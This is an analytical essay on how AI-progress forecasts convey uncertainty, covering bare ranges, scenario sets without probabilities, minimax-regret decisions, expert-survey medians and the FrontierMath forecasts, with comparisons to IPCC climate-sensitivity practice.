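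The interval describes an average over 11 past years, and the next four may not resemble it. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that progress came in bursts. Measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing power, 72% of the gains came from one change, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's chatbots are based. The gains also depended on the size of the training run, and may have totaled only 20-fold for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Ho and colleagues' average implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never saw a gain that large in their data and urge caution about extrapolating it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks more directly by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less computing power, but too few models are suitable to test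 whether the gains depend on size.

Progress could fall below the lower end of the range if the next four years bring no change as important as the transformer. It could also exceed the upper end, because Ho and colleagues left out improvements that developers make after initial training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly important source of progress. A range for 2030 should therefore be wider than the range for the past, but the key points of the Safety Report use the same two numbers for both.

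### Doubling every four to seven months

In the summary of its UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a different kind of range. It writes that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete "has been doubling every four to seven months". A chart some 20 pages later shows two trend lines, with task length doubling every 6.6 months on the longer trend and every 4.6 months since October 2024. Without the chart, most readers would take the range to mean that researchers know the current rate only roughly.

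The range appears to combine the estimates for these two periods, though the panel doesn't explain why 4.6 became four and not five. It is closest to a spread of published estimates, but these two estimates measure different periods. If a car travels at 40 miles an hour in the morning and 60 in the afternoon, "between 40 and 60" describes its speed correctly but omits that it sped up. Proponents of the gradual and fast views disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, so the range leaves out the most relevant information in the chart. The panel does write elsewhere that improvement is "potentially accelerating".

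The Government Office for Science put the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours by February 2028, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 770 hours, or 19 weeks. A ministry deciding which jobs to study would want to know which of these to expect. That depends on whether the faster pace since October 2024 is a lasting change or a temporary burst, and the faster trend is based on fewer data points.

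The range also leaves out a faster estimate that was already public. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, six months before the panel reported, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or just under three months. At that rate the horizon would grow almost 300-fold in two years. In March, METR lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20%, which would probably make the doubling time a little longer. There may be good reasons to prefer the slower figures, but a reader who sees "four to seven months" would assume that nobody had found a doubling time of about three months.

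On economics, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a wide range and then a central estimate. It reports conservative estimates in which AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Intermediate estimates put gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The range is a spread of published estimates, and the panel understates it by saying that forecasts "span an order of magnitude", since a tenfold rise is more than a hundred times as large as a 7% rise.

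The panel then cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. It reports their median forecast for the United States as 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. It also reports that most of the disagreement among the experts remained when they assumed the same speed of AI progress. An official can learn from this that the dispute is mostly about how the economy will absorb AI, which the range alone would not show.

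However, the panel describes the median in two ways, which makes it unclear what the 1.2% measures. In the text, it is AI's contribution to productivity growth. In the footnote, it appears to be the economists' median alone, and to cover all productivity growth. If AI contributed 1.2% a year for ten years, productivity would rise by nearly 13%, far above the conservative estimate. If 1.2% is all productivity growth, some of it would have happened without AI, and the conservative economists might not dispute it.

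### Why a writer might give only the bounds

The best argument for omitting a central estimate comes from the economist Charles Manski. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticised analysts who give governments a single number when their data support only a range. One of his examples was the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's ten-year cost.

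Suppose a ministry asks 100 firms whether they use AI agents. Eighty reply, and 30 of those say yes. If the answers are true, between 30% and 50% of the 100 firms use agents, depending on how many of the 20 that did not reply use them. The obvious central estimate, 37.5% (30 out of 80), assumes that the firms that did not reply use agents at the same rate as those that did, which the survey cannot test. A minister who receives only that figure is relying on an assumption she has not seen. Manski would have the analyst publish the bounds first and then show how much each further assumption narrows them.

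The argument for giving a range without a central estimate is strong for the pace of AI to 2030. People who disagree about whether AI systems can speed up AI research will draw different central estimates from the same data, so a writer who picks one takes a side. Using the median of everyone's guesses doesn't avoid this, as the split panel showed. Also, as a report passes from scientists to officials to ministers, somebody may shorten "about three, possibly two to six" to "three".

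But Manski's argument applies only to bounds that must contain the true value if the stated assumptions hold. The share of firms cannot be 60%, whatever the firms that did not respond are doing. The two-to-six range could miss the true value, because it is a confidence interval from one formula. It also came with a central estimate that required no assumptions beyond those behind the interval. Leaving out that estimate did not make the presentation more honest, and it deprived readers of the most useful number in the study.

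### How readers fill in the middle

The main objection to giving only bounds is that readers will assume a central estimate anyway, and different readers will assume different ones. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory tested this in three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (2015). They showed people ranges for various quantities, with no information about the values in between, and had them choose whether all values were equally likely, central values were more likely, or extreme values were more likely.

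The European Food Safety Authority summarises the results in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Participants divided fairly evenly between "all equally likely" and "central values more likely", and a small percentage thought the extremes were more likely. Answers were similar whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for the probability of an event. When the researchers added a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer people thought that all values were equally likely or that the extremes were more likely.

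If officials read ranges in the same way, roughly half of those who see "two to six times a year" will think six is as likely as three. Training in statistics may not help. The more numerate participants in these studies were more likely to favour the central values, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate people were more prone to treat all the values as about equally likely. Given these conflicting findings, a writer cannot count on expert readers to infer the central estimate correctly.

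People's motivations and worldviews also affect which values in an ambiguous range they think likelier, according to two further studies in *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017). The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It weakened, and in one instance disappeared, when a graph made the correct reading clear. This suggests that a minister who wants to attract data centres and one who wants to regulate them could both read that AI's pace is "four to seven months" and come away more confident. A range without a central estimate may therefore deepen the disagreement it was meant to report neutrally.

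Giving a central estimate does not always stop readers from focusing on the top of a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes an early study in which Johnson and Slovic told a convenience sample of Americans that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10. About half of the participants thought the highest number was the correct one. The review calls this only a potential bias, and the frightening subject may have contributed to it. AI also frightens some readers, who might respond to ranges in the same way.

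Writers sometimes drop the range and print only the central estimate, because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects including climate change and immigration statistics, with the uncertainty given in words or as a numerical range. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. People's prior beliefs about a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

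*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. A range may have made participants trust the number slightly less, but it did not affect their trust in the source. Both experiments compared disclosing uncertainty with leaving it out, and both used facts about the present or past, so they don't show how people react to a forecast with no central number. They do suggest that Bengio and colleagues could print "about three times a year, with a range of two to six" without losing much trust.

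### Climate scientists and the missing best estimate

Climate scientists have given, withdrawn and then restored a central estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has reported this quantity in every major assessment.

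The range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C is older than the statistics that now go with it. According to *Boundary objects*, it began as a summary of values from different climate models, and the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented it to governments in Berlin in 1995 as one of his key messages. At that time it was still a spread of published estimates. In 2007, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and a most likely value of about 3°C.

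In 2013, the IPCC returned to a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and dropped the most likely value. It explained in a footnote that it could give no best estimate because of "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies". Some studies based on observed warming had produced lower values than the climate models had. Pearce (2013), writing on a University of Nottingham blog the day the summary came out, pointed out that this was a notable break from the previous report.

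The 2013 range had no central estimate, but it did come with probabilities. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) calls the range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. The technical summary, which GreenFacts reproduces, rates a value below 1°C as extremely unlikely (a probability of at most 5%) and a value above 6°C as very unlikely (at most 10%). A government designing sea defences could use those figures to plan for the worst cases even without a best estimate. The AI reports give no probabilities for their ranges of "two to six times a year" and "four to seven months", or for values outside them.

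The IPCC restored the best estimate of 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. By then, researchers had a better way to combine the evidence and a better explanation of why the observed warming had pointed to low values. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) had combined evidence from the physical processes that determine climate sensitivity, the historical record and the climates of the distant past in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. According to Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity*, they found little evidence for a value below 2°C and some evidence against one above 4.5°C. Researchers can exclude a value more confidently when it fits poorly with all three kinds of evidence than when it conflicts with only one.

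Some researchers think this was a mistake. *Is Seeking Certainty in Climate Sensitivity Measures Counterproductive* argues that the method used to combine the evidence handles surprises badly, and that a narrower range could do harm because the damage from higher warming than expected is much worse than the waste from over-preparing. The same could be true of AI. But the worry is mainly about lowering the upper end of the range, and a report can give a central estimate without doing that.

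Researchers on the pace of AI do not yet have three independent kinds of evidence that agree, so Bengio and the UN panel may be right not to give a best estimate for 2030. They could still explain why they give none, as the IPCC did in 2013. They can, however, give best estimates for past growth. Instead of "four to seven months", the UN panel could have written that the time horizon doubled about every seven months on the longer trend, and about every four and a half months since October 2024.

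## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future and the path to it. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues has four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK Government Office for Science document has five. Both sets range from weak progress to systems that match or beat people at nearly all cognitive work. Officials will want to know how likely each scenario is, but neither document gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues leave them out "given the uncertainty regarding future AI trajectories". The Government Office for Science puts estimates of likelihood "outside the scope of this report". It gives no reason there, but writes elsewhere that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

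Both follow established practice. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) distinguishes projections, which may come with probabilities, from scenarios, which "do not ascribe likelihoods".

### The argument for leaving the odds out

Neither document argues the point at length. The argument, pieced together from their remarks, is that any probability would be arbitrary because there is no agreed model of AI progress, and that policymakers can manage without probabilities because a good plan should hold up in every scenario.

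There is, for the most part, no agreed model of AI progress. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) applies the term "deep uncertainty" to disputes over models, probabilities and how to rank the results. The dispute over models is enough for AI progress to qualify, because people who disagree about whether AI can speed up AI research would write different equations. Still, the OECD's scenarios involve some modelling. To make the fastest one concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended past trends to mid-2030 and assumed that each doubling of task length would come 10% faster than the one before. Forecasters could say how likely they think that is.

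The claim that any probability would be arbitrary is much weaker. The OECD team asked the experts it interviewed what level of performance they expected in 2030, and their answers matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some included acceleration. The team therefore had limited evidence, from nine people it had chosen itself, that experts expected the two middle scenarios more than the two at the ends. This finding appears on page 40 but not in the executive summary, which does say that the experts thought none of the scenarios could be ruled out and had little confidence in their own predictions. Nine interviews are too few to turn into percentages, but a sentence in the summary about what the experts expected would have been useful to a minister.

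The UK document also contains judgements of likelihood. Its first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", and none of its five scenarios has progress stalling, although the OECD paper treats a stall as plausible. Leaving a scenario out implies that it is too unlikely to plan for. *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, a chapter of a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, makes the converse point that developers must think every scenario they include likely enough to be worth analysing.

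A better reason not to assign probabilities is that the scenarios overlap and leave gaps. Probabilities have to add up to 100% across outcomes that exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. One expert might classify that future as "Progress Stalls" and another as "Progress Continues", and so give different probabilities for a stall even though they expect the same thing.

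But this is a reason to leave the narratives as they are and instead give a probability for a measurable outcome, such as whether, by the end of 2030, AI systems will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a year.

Some plans make sense in every scenario. Teaching officials how AI systems work, for example, is worth the money whether progress stalls or accelerates. Expensive plans rarely make sense in every scenario, because the measures a government would most want after a sharp acceleration are often the ones it would most regret paying for after a stall.

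### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Twenty-five years ago, climate scientists debated whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000, the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100, built with six computer models. The report said that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. Some uncertainties come from factors that analysts left out because nobody knows about them, and the report calls these "in principle, non-quantifiable and irreducible". In 2001, the IPCC's next assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without probabilities.

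Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that year. He made his case more fully in *Climate Change* (Schneider 2006), where he argued that risk is probability multiplied by consequence, so a politician weighing global warming against housing or clean water needs to know both. If scientists don't give probabilities, he wrote, politicians will have to guess what the experts think. He recalled a meeting in Marrakech at which almost all of the scenario authors defended calling six of the scenarios "equally sound", which he thought ridiculous. He often asked his audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing was more probable than one of business as usual and personal gain, and of the thousands who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen chose sharing.

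Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Their side's main reason was that emissions depend on what societies choose to do, and such choices, unlike rolls of dice, have no objective odds. Schneider summed up what his colleagues kept telling him as "It's the future, and it's a social future and unknowable".

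Schneider answered by asking why, in that case, everyone wasn't working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid from hitting the Earth. People don't, he argued, because they know that the odds are about one in 100 million a year. The example shows that odds matter when they exist, but not that they exist for emissions. The asteroid figure is based on a physical record of past impacts, and there is no similar record for the energy policies of 2080. Schneider accepted that his odds would be subjective and might deserve little confidence, but thought them better than none. In testimony to a US Senate committee, he called probabilities for emissions scenarios the next step for researchers and predicted that the answers would remain "controversial and assumption-bound" for a considerable time (Schneider, 2003).

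His prediction that users would supply their own odds came true fifteen days after Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply, when *Science* published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001) by the climate scientists Wigley and Raper. They wanted to estimate how likely different amounts of warming were. Because the IPCC had given no likelihoods, they treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely. They combined these with probabilities for the physical uncertainties in 109,375 runs of a simple climate model, and found a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7°C and 4.9°C and a 0.6% chance that it would exceed 5.8°C.

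That last figure depends on how many high-emission scenarios the IPCC's authors happened to write, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If they had written ten more, the same method would have given a higher chance of extreme warming, though nothing about the world would have changed. Wigley and Raper acknowledged the assumption and wrote that it needed further investigation.

The dispute continues in finance, where investors must price climate risk. Rebonato, in *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, argues that deliberately leaving out probabilities makes assets harder to value. He estimates the probabilities in two ways. One uses as little information as possible, and the other starts from economists' recommended carbon prices and adjusts for how far governments have followed such advice. Both give a median warming of about 2.7°C by 2100. This agreement is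 some evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, though both methods could share a mistake.

Schneider's point about users applies fully to AI, because a minister who reads four scenarios will form some view of which is most likely, whether or not the report gives probabilities. The argument from social choice applies only in part. Whether AI systems can do useful research without waiting for slow experiments depends on the technology, not on anyone's choice, but Hobbs and colleagues write that acceleration could also come from faster investment, rapid public adoption or policy, which are choices. Odds for AI in 2030 can also be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of emissions in 2100, which the forecasters will never see tested.

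A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts by influencing policy. If ministers read that acceleration is likely and respond with strict rules, acceleration may become less likely. The chapter for the US Climate Change Science Program treats this as a serious problem for national officials who use emissions scenarios to decide on emissions policy, but a smaller one for countries that have little effect on the global total. Britain similarly has little effect on the most advanced AI, much of which American and Chinese companies develop. The UK scenarios already assume no intervention by the UK government, so the Government Office for Science could give probabilities on the same assumption. British policy would probably not make them much less accurate, though the US government would find this approach harder.

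### How the number of scenarios suggests odds

A reader with no other information may give every scenario the same weight. With the OECD's four scenarios, this gives acceleration a 25% chance. With the UK's five, only one of which has progress taking off, the chance is 20%. But the UK document also groups its five scenarios into three trajectories (slowed, continued and taken off), and weighting those equally gives 33%. A reader of the UK document can therefore reach two different probabilities for the same event, depending on whether they count scenarios or trajectories. The chance that progress will slow or stall also varies, from 50% with the OECD's scenarios to 40% (two scenarios of five) or 33% (one trajectory of three) with the UK's.

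Craig Fox and Robert Clemen tested this tendency in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). In five studies, they asked people for the probabilities of a set of events and examined how the answers depended on how the possibilities were divided. The answers leaned towards equal probabilities for the listed possibilities. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

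Suppose an official would give acceleration a 10% chance after careful thought, but she starts by assigning every listed outcome the same probability and adjusts only halfway toward 10%. Her estimate would be 17.5% after reading the OECD paper. It would be 15% if she counted the UK's scenarios and about 22% if she counted its trajectories. Fox and Clemen's participants had to state probabilities, which readers of a scenario report seldom do, so the effect on an official's decisions could be smaller.

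Users can misread a set of scenarios by weighting them equally, but also by favouring the middle one. The chapter for the US Climate Change Science Program warns that when developers offer a high, a low and a middle scenario, users may pick the middle one and treat it as a confident forecast. Many developers therefore prefer an even number. The OECD has four scenarios, so none is in the middle. The UK has five, and an official who defaults to the middle one, "Augmented Growth", will pick one of the most optimistic, in which labour markets adapt, most AI systems are secure and the economy booms.

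The chapter also describes the opposite error, in which readers may give an extreme scenario too much weight because it is vivid or because they assume the developers included it because they thought it likely. Many users avoid both errors by using only a few of the scenarios. Nearly all later analyses used only one or two of the six emissions scenarios the IPCC published in 1992, and most analyses based on the 40 scenarios of 2000 used two or three.

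Counting the UK scenarios to judge likelihood is especially unsafe because of how the team chose them. For the original 2023 set, the team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most "diverse and informative" (Government Office for Science). The 2026 set uses the same general method. Voting for variety is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing a policy, but it tends to favour unusual futures over several similar ones, even if the similar ones are together far more likely.

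### Choosing a policy without odds

Lempert and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to probabilities. The group includes Nakicenovic, from the emissions dispute, and Michael Schlesinger, who had himself published a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. The usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", is to agree on the probabilities and then choose the policy with the best average result. They would often start from the policies instead.

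In robust decision-making, a method that Lempert developed with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, a computer generates many plausible futures and calculates how each policy would do in each one. Analysts look for a policy that does well in most of them compared with the alternatives. Next they identify the futures in which it does badly and check whether a cheap precaution would help. They wait until then to ask how likely those bad futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

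An example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose a ministry can wait for better evidence, prepare by funding monitoring and drafting emergency powers, or act now by enforcing strict rules. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, including both wasted spending and harm the policy fails to prevent. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is that loss minus the smallest loss any of the three policies would have produced in the same scenario.

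| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 40 (10) | 150 (120) | 120 |
| Prepare | 20 (20) | 20 (10) | 30 (0) | 80 (50) | 50 |
| Act now | 60 (60) | 50 (40) | 40 (10) | 30 (0) | 60 |

If the ministry has probabilities, it can multiply each loss by the probability of its scenario and add up the results for each option. A sceptic about rapid progress might give the four scenarios, from left to right, 30%, 40%, 25% and 5%. The expected losses are £21.5 billion for waiting, £25.5 billion for preparing and £49.5 billion for acting now, so the sceptic would wait. Someone who expects fast progress might give them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The expected losses become £74 billion, £47 billion and £40 billion, so this person would act now.

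Minimax regret is a rule that uses no probabilities. The ministry finds the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. In symbols, if $L(p,s)$ is the loss from policy $p$ in scenario $s$, it chooses the $p$ that minimises

$$\max_{s}\left[L(p,s)-\min_{q}L(q,s)\right]$$

where $q$ runs over all the policies available. Preparing wins, with a largest regret of £50 billion.

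Minimax regret lets the ministry choose without siding with anyone on probabilities, but the answer depends heavily on which scenarios are on the list, so it leaves the judgement of likelihood to whoever chose them. If the writers had left out acceleration as too speculative, the largest regrets would be £10 billion for waiting, £20 billion for preparing and £60 billion for acting now, and the ministry would wait. If they had left out the stall, as the UK's writers did, the figures would be £120 billion, £50 billion and £40 billion, and it would act now. Expected loss gives a scenario with a 5% chance a 5% weight, whereas minimax regret counts it in full if it is listed and ignores it otherwise.

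Omitting any one future is likely to matter less when there are thousands instead of four, but analysts still have to decide which models and ranges to include. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this and advise critics to look for plausible futures the analysts neglected. They also argue that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because it forces people to decide openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to.

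There is a good reason to keep probabilities out of the early stages of scenario planning. Decision-makers tend to treat any published probabilities as a true measure of what will happen, and to believe the experts whose estimates suit their own values and priorities. If a report gave acceleration a 20% chance, readers would probably argue about that figure, even though 15% or 30% might lead to the same policy.

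The table can show when the probability of acceleration affects the choice of policy. If the ministry treats the other three scenarios as equally likely and varies only the chance of acceleration, waiting has the lowest expected loss below about 9%, preparing between 9% and 35%, and acting now above 35%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 30% should therefore both recommend preparing, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. So should a reader who got 20%, 25% or 33% by counting scenarios, but only because the invented losses in this example make preparing the best choice across a wide range of probabilities.

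The two panels of experts who both averaged 30% would give a minister different advice. All ten members of the undecided panel would prepare. On the split panel, the five who put the chance of acceleration at 5% would wait, and the five who put it at 55% would act now. A minister who used the split panel's average would prepare, which none of its members recommends. With the break-even figures, she could ask each expert whether the chance is below 9%, between 9% and 35%, or above 35%, which is easier to answer than a request for the odds of four overlapping scenarios.

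## Numerical forecasts and words such as "plausible" and "likely"

The 2026 Safety Report quotes forecasts of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this acceleration a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists selected for an accurate record on past questions, gave it 8%. That estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects.

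Elsewhere, the Safety Report calls the same prospect "plausible". Forecasters commit to more when they give a number than when they use that word, and readers can later check the number against events. But readers also need to know what was asked and who answered.

### Eighteen people and a demanding question

The figures match those of a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict. METR (2025) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had research experience in machine learning. METR warns that the experts do not represent AI experts in general. Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot, but an official would not know from this that there were only eight "AI forecasting experts".

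The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

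This threshold is very high because growth compounds. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it grows by $g^6$ in six years, and achieving the same growth in two years requires a factor of $g^3$ each year. According to the Safety Report, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so $g$ is about 15. Three times that pace would mean 15<sup>3</sup>, or 3,375-fold, growth every year. Twice the pace would mean 225-fold growth every year, which would still count as a "no". A superforecaster who answered 8% may therefore have expected a considerable acceleration.

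The deadline was also close, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, about 16 months after METR published the results. Bengio and colleagues introduce the figures with a sentence about acceleration in the coming decade, but an expert who was sure that the acceleration would come in 2031 should have answered close to zero.

### What a median conceals

The median of eight answers is the average of the fourth and fifth when they are ranked, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about the other six. Suppose the experts had answered 15%, 18%, 19%, 20%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 25%. The median is 20%, and replacing any one expert with somebody who says 50% would hardly change it. If they had instead answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 90%, the median would still be 20%, but replacing the expert who said 10% with somebody who says 50% would double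 it to 40%. The mean of this second set is about 35%, roughly the level at which the ministry in the previous section's invented example would switch from preparing to acting now.

These answers are made up, but the concern applies to the real survey. METR describes some of its aggregate figures as fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The Safety Report gives no spread for the 20% or the 8%.

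*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a larger project by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations each month. On many questions, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, judging that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low one and a 25% chance of exceeding the high one. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's three answers, which lets them separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Over the first three rounds, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

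The same calculation would distinguish the three panels that all averaged 30% earlier. If expert $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{average of } (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The last term measures disagreement among the experts. It is 0% of the total on the undecided panel, 11% on the lopsided panel and 30% on the split panel. A report could state that share in a few words next to the median.

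Readers can misunderstand the numbers from even a well-run survey. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and their summary said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. A critic pointed out the problem, and the institute changed the wording in its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the project. An official could easily have quoted the figures as probabilities, because they address the dispute over pace more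 directly than almost any others.

### Which event would bring forecasters together

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. A policymaker can compare it with the unconditional forecast to see whether the event would lead any forecasters to change their estimates.

Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI systems do better than people on month-long research projects. This figure applies only to the superforecasters, whose estimate of the chance of acceleration rose from 8%. Because the sentence directly follows figures for both groups, it could be read as saying that the experts' estimate fell from 20% to 18%, when it rose to 20.5%. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most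 of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

That is only true if the AI systems succeed. If $A$ is acceleration and $E$ is success on the projects, each forecaster's probabilities should satisfy

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

Medians don't have to obey this formula exactly, but it gives a rough idea of how failure would change the forecasts. If superforecasters put the chance of success at 30%, failure would lower their estimate from 8% to about 4%. If experts thought success and failure equally likely, failure would lower their estimate only from 20% to 19.5%, and the gap between the groups would widen. Failure would lower the experts' estimate to 8% only if they had been 96% sure of success beforehand. A government could usefully fund a test with month-long projects, but failure might leave the two groups further apart.

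The survey also identified evidence that would not bring the two groups closer together. Both thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would reveal little about acceleration, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One participant suspected that developers would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally. The Safety Report's main empirical evidence on AI research automation comes from a similar test. The groups would disagree more if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, because the pilot's experts would then consider acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

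The largest disagreement in the survey was about consequences. Participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The superforecasters were split on this and doubted that AGI would have such effects anyway. The Safety Report's passage on acceleration leaves this out, so an official might think the two groups would give similar advice once they agreed about pace.

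Readers can also misread a forecast by dropping its condition. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median year, assuming this happens. A newspaper could leave out that assumption and report "experts expect AGI by 2050", although the two figures together imply only about a 40% chance by then.

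### Checking a forecast against FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Bengio and colleagues quote experts as giving a 50% chance that AI will reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and the same chance that it will reach 75% by 2030. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the leading score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Taken at face value, that score already exceeds what the median expert expected at the end of 2030.

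The two figures cover the same problems, since Murphy and colleagues asked about all three of the original tiers and the UN panel's chart also covers Tiers 1 to 3. About a quarter of the problems are near the level of top undergraduates or olympiad contestants, half need serious graduate knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist. The Safety Report describes the problems in the forecast as "undergraduate-level", which makes the forecast seem much less impressive than it is. The forecast dates are also later than they sound, since "by 2027" means by 1 January 2028.

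Although the tiers match, the official answers may differ. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, disclosed on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It published a corrected version a month later. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems in these tiers and five removed, which makes 128 of the original 300. If the official answers to all 128 were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 57% on the old version. The UN panel's 88% is far higher, so it was presumably a score on the corrected problems.

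The experts' forecasts were for the old version, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The experts forecast 31% for the end of 2025 and 55% for the end of 2027, which implies about 37% by the middle of 2026 if scores rise in a straight line. Their forecasts were therefore also too low for the old version, though by much less than comparing 55% with 88% suggests. The 50% also warrants some caution, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the ones Epoch AI held back, but the difference was not statistically significant.

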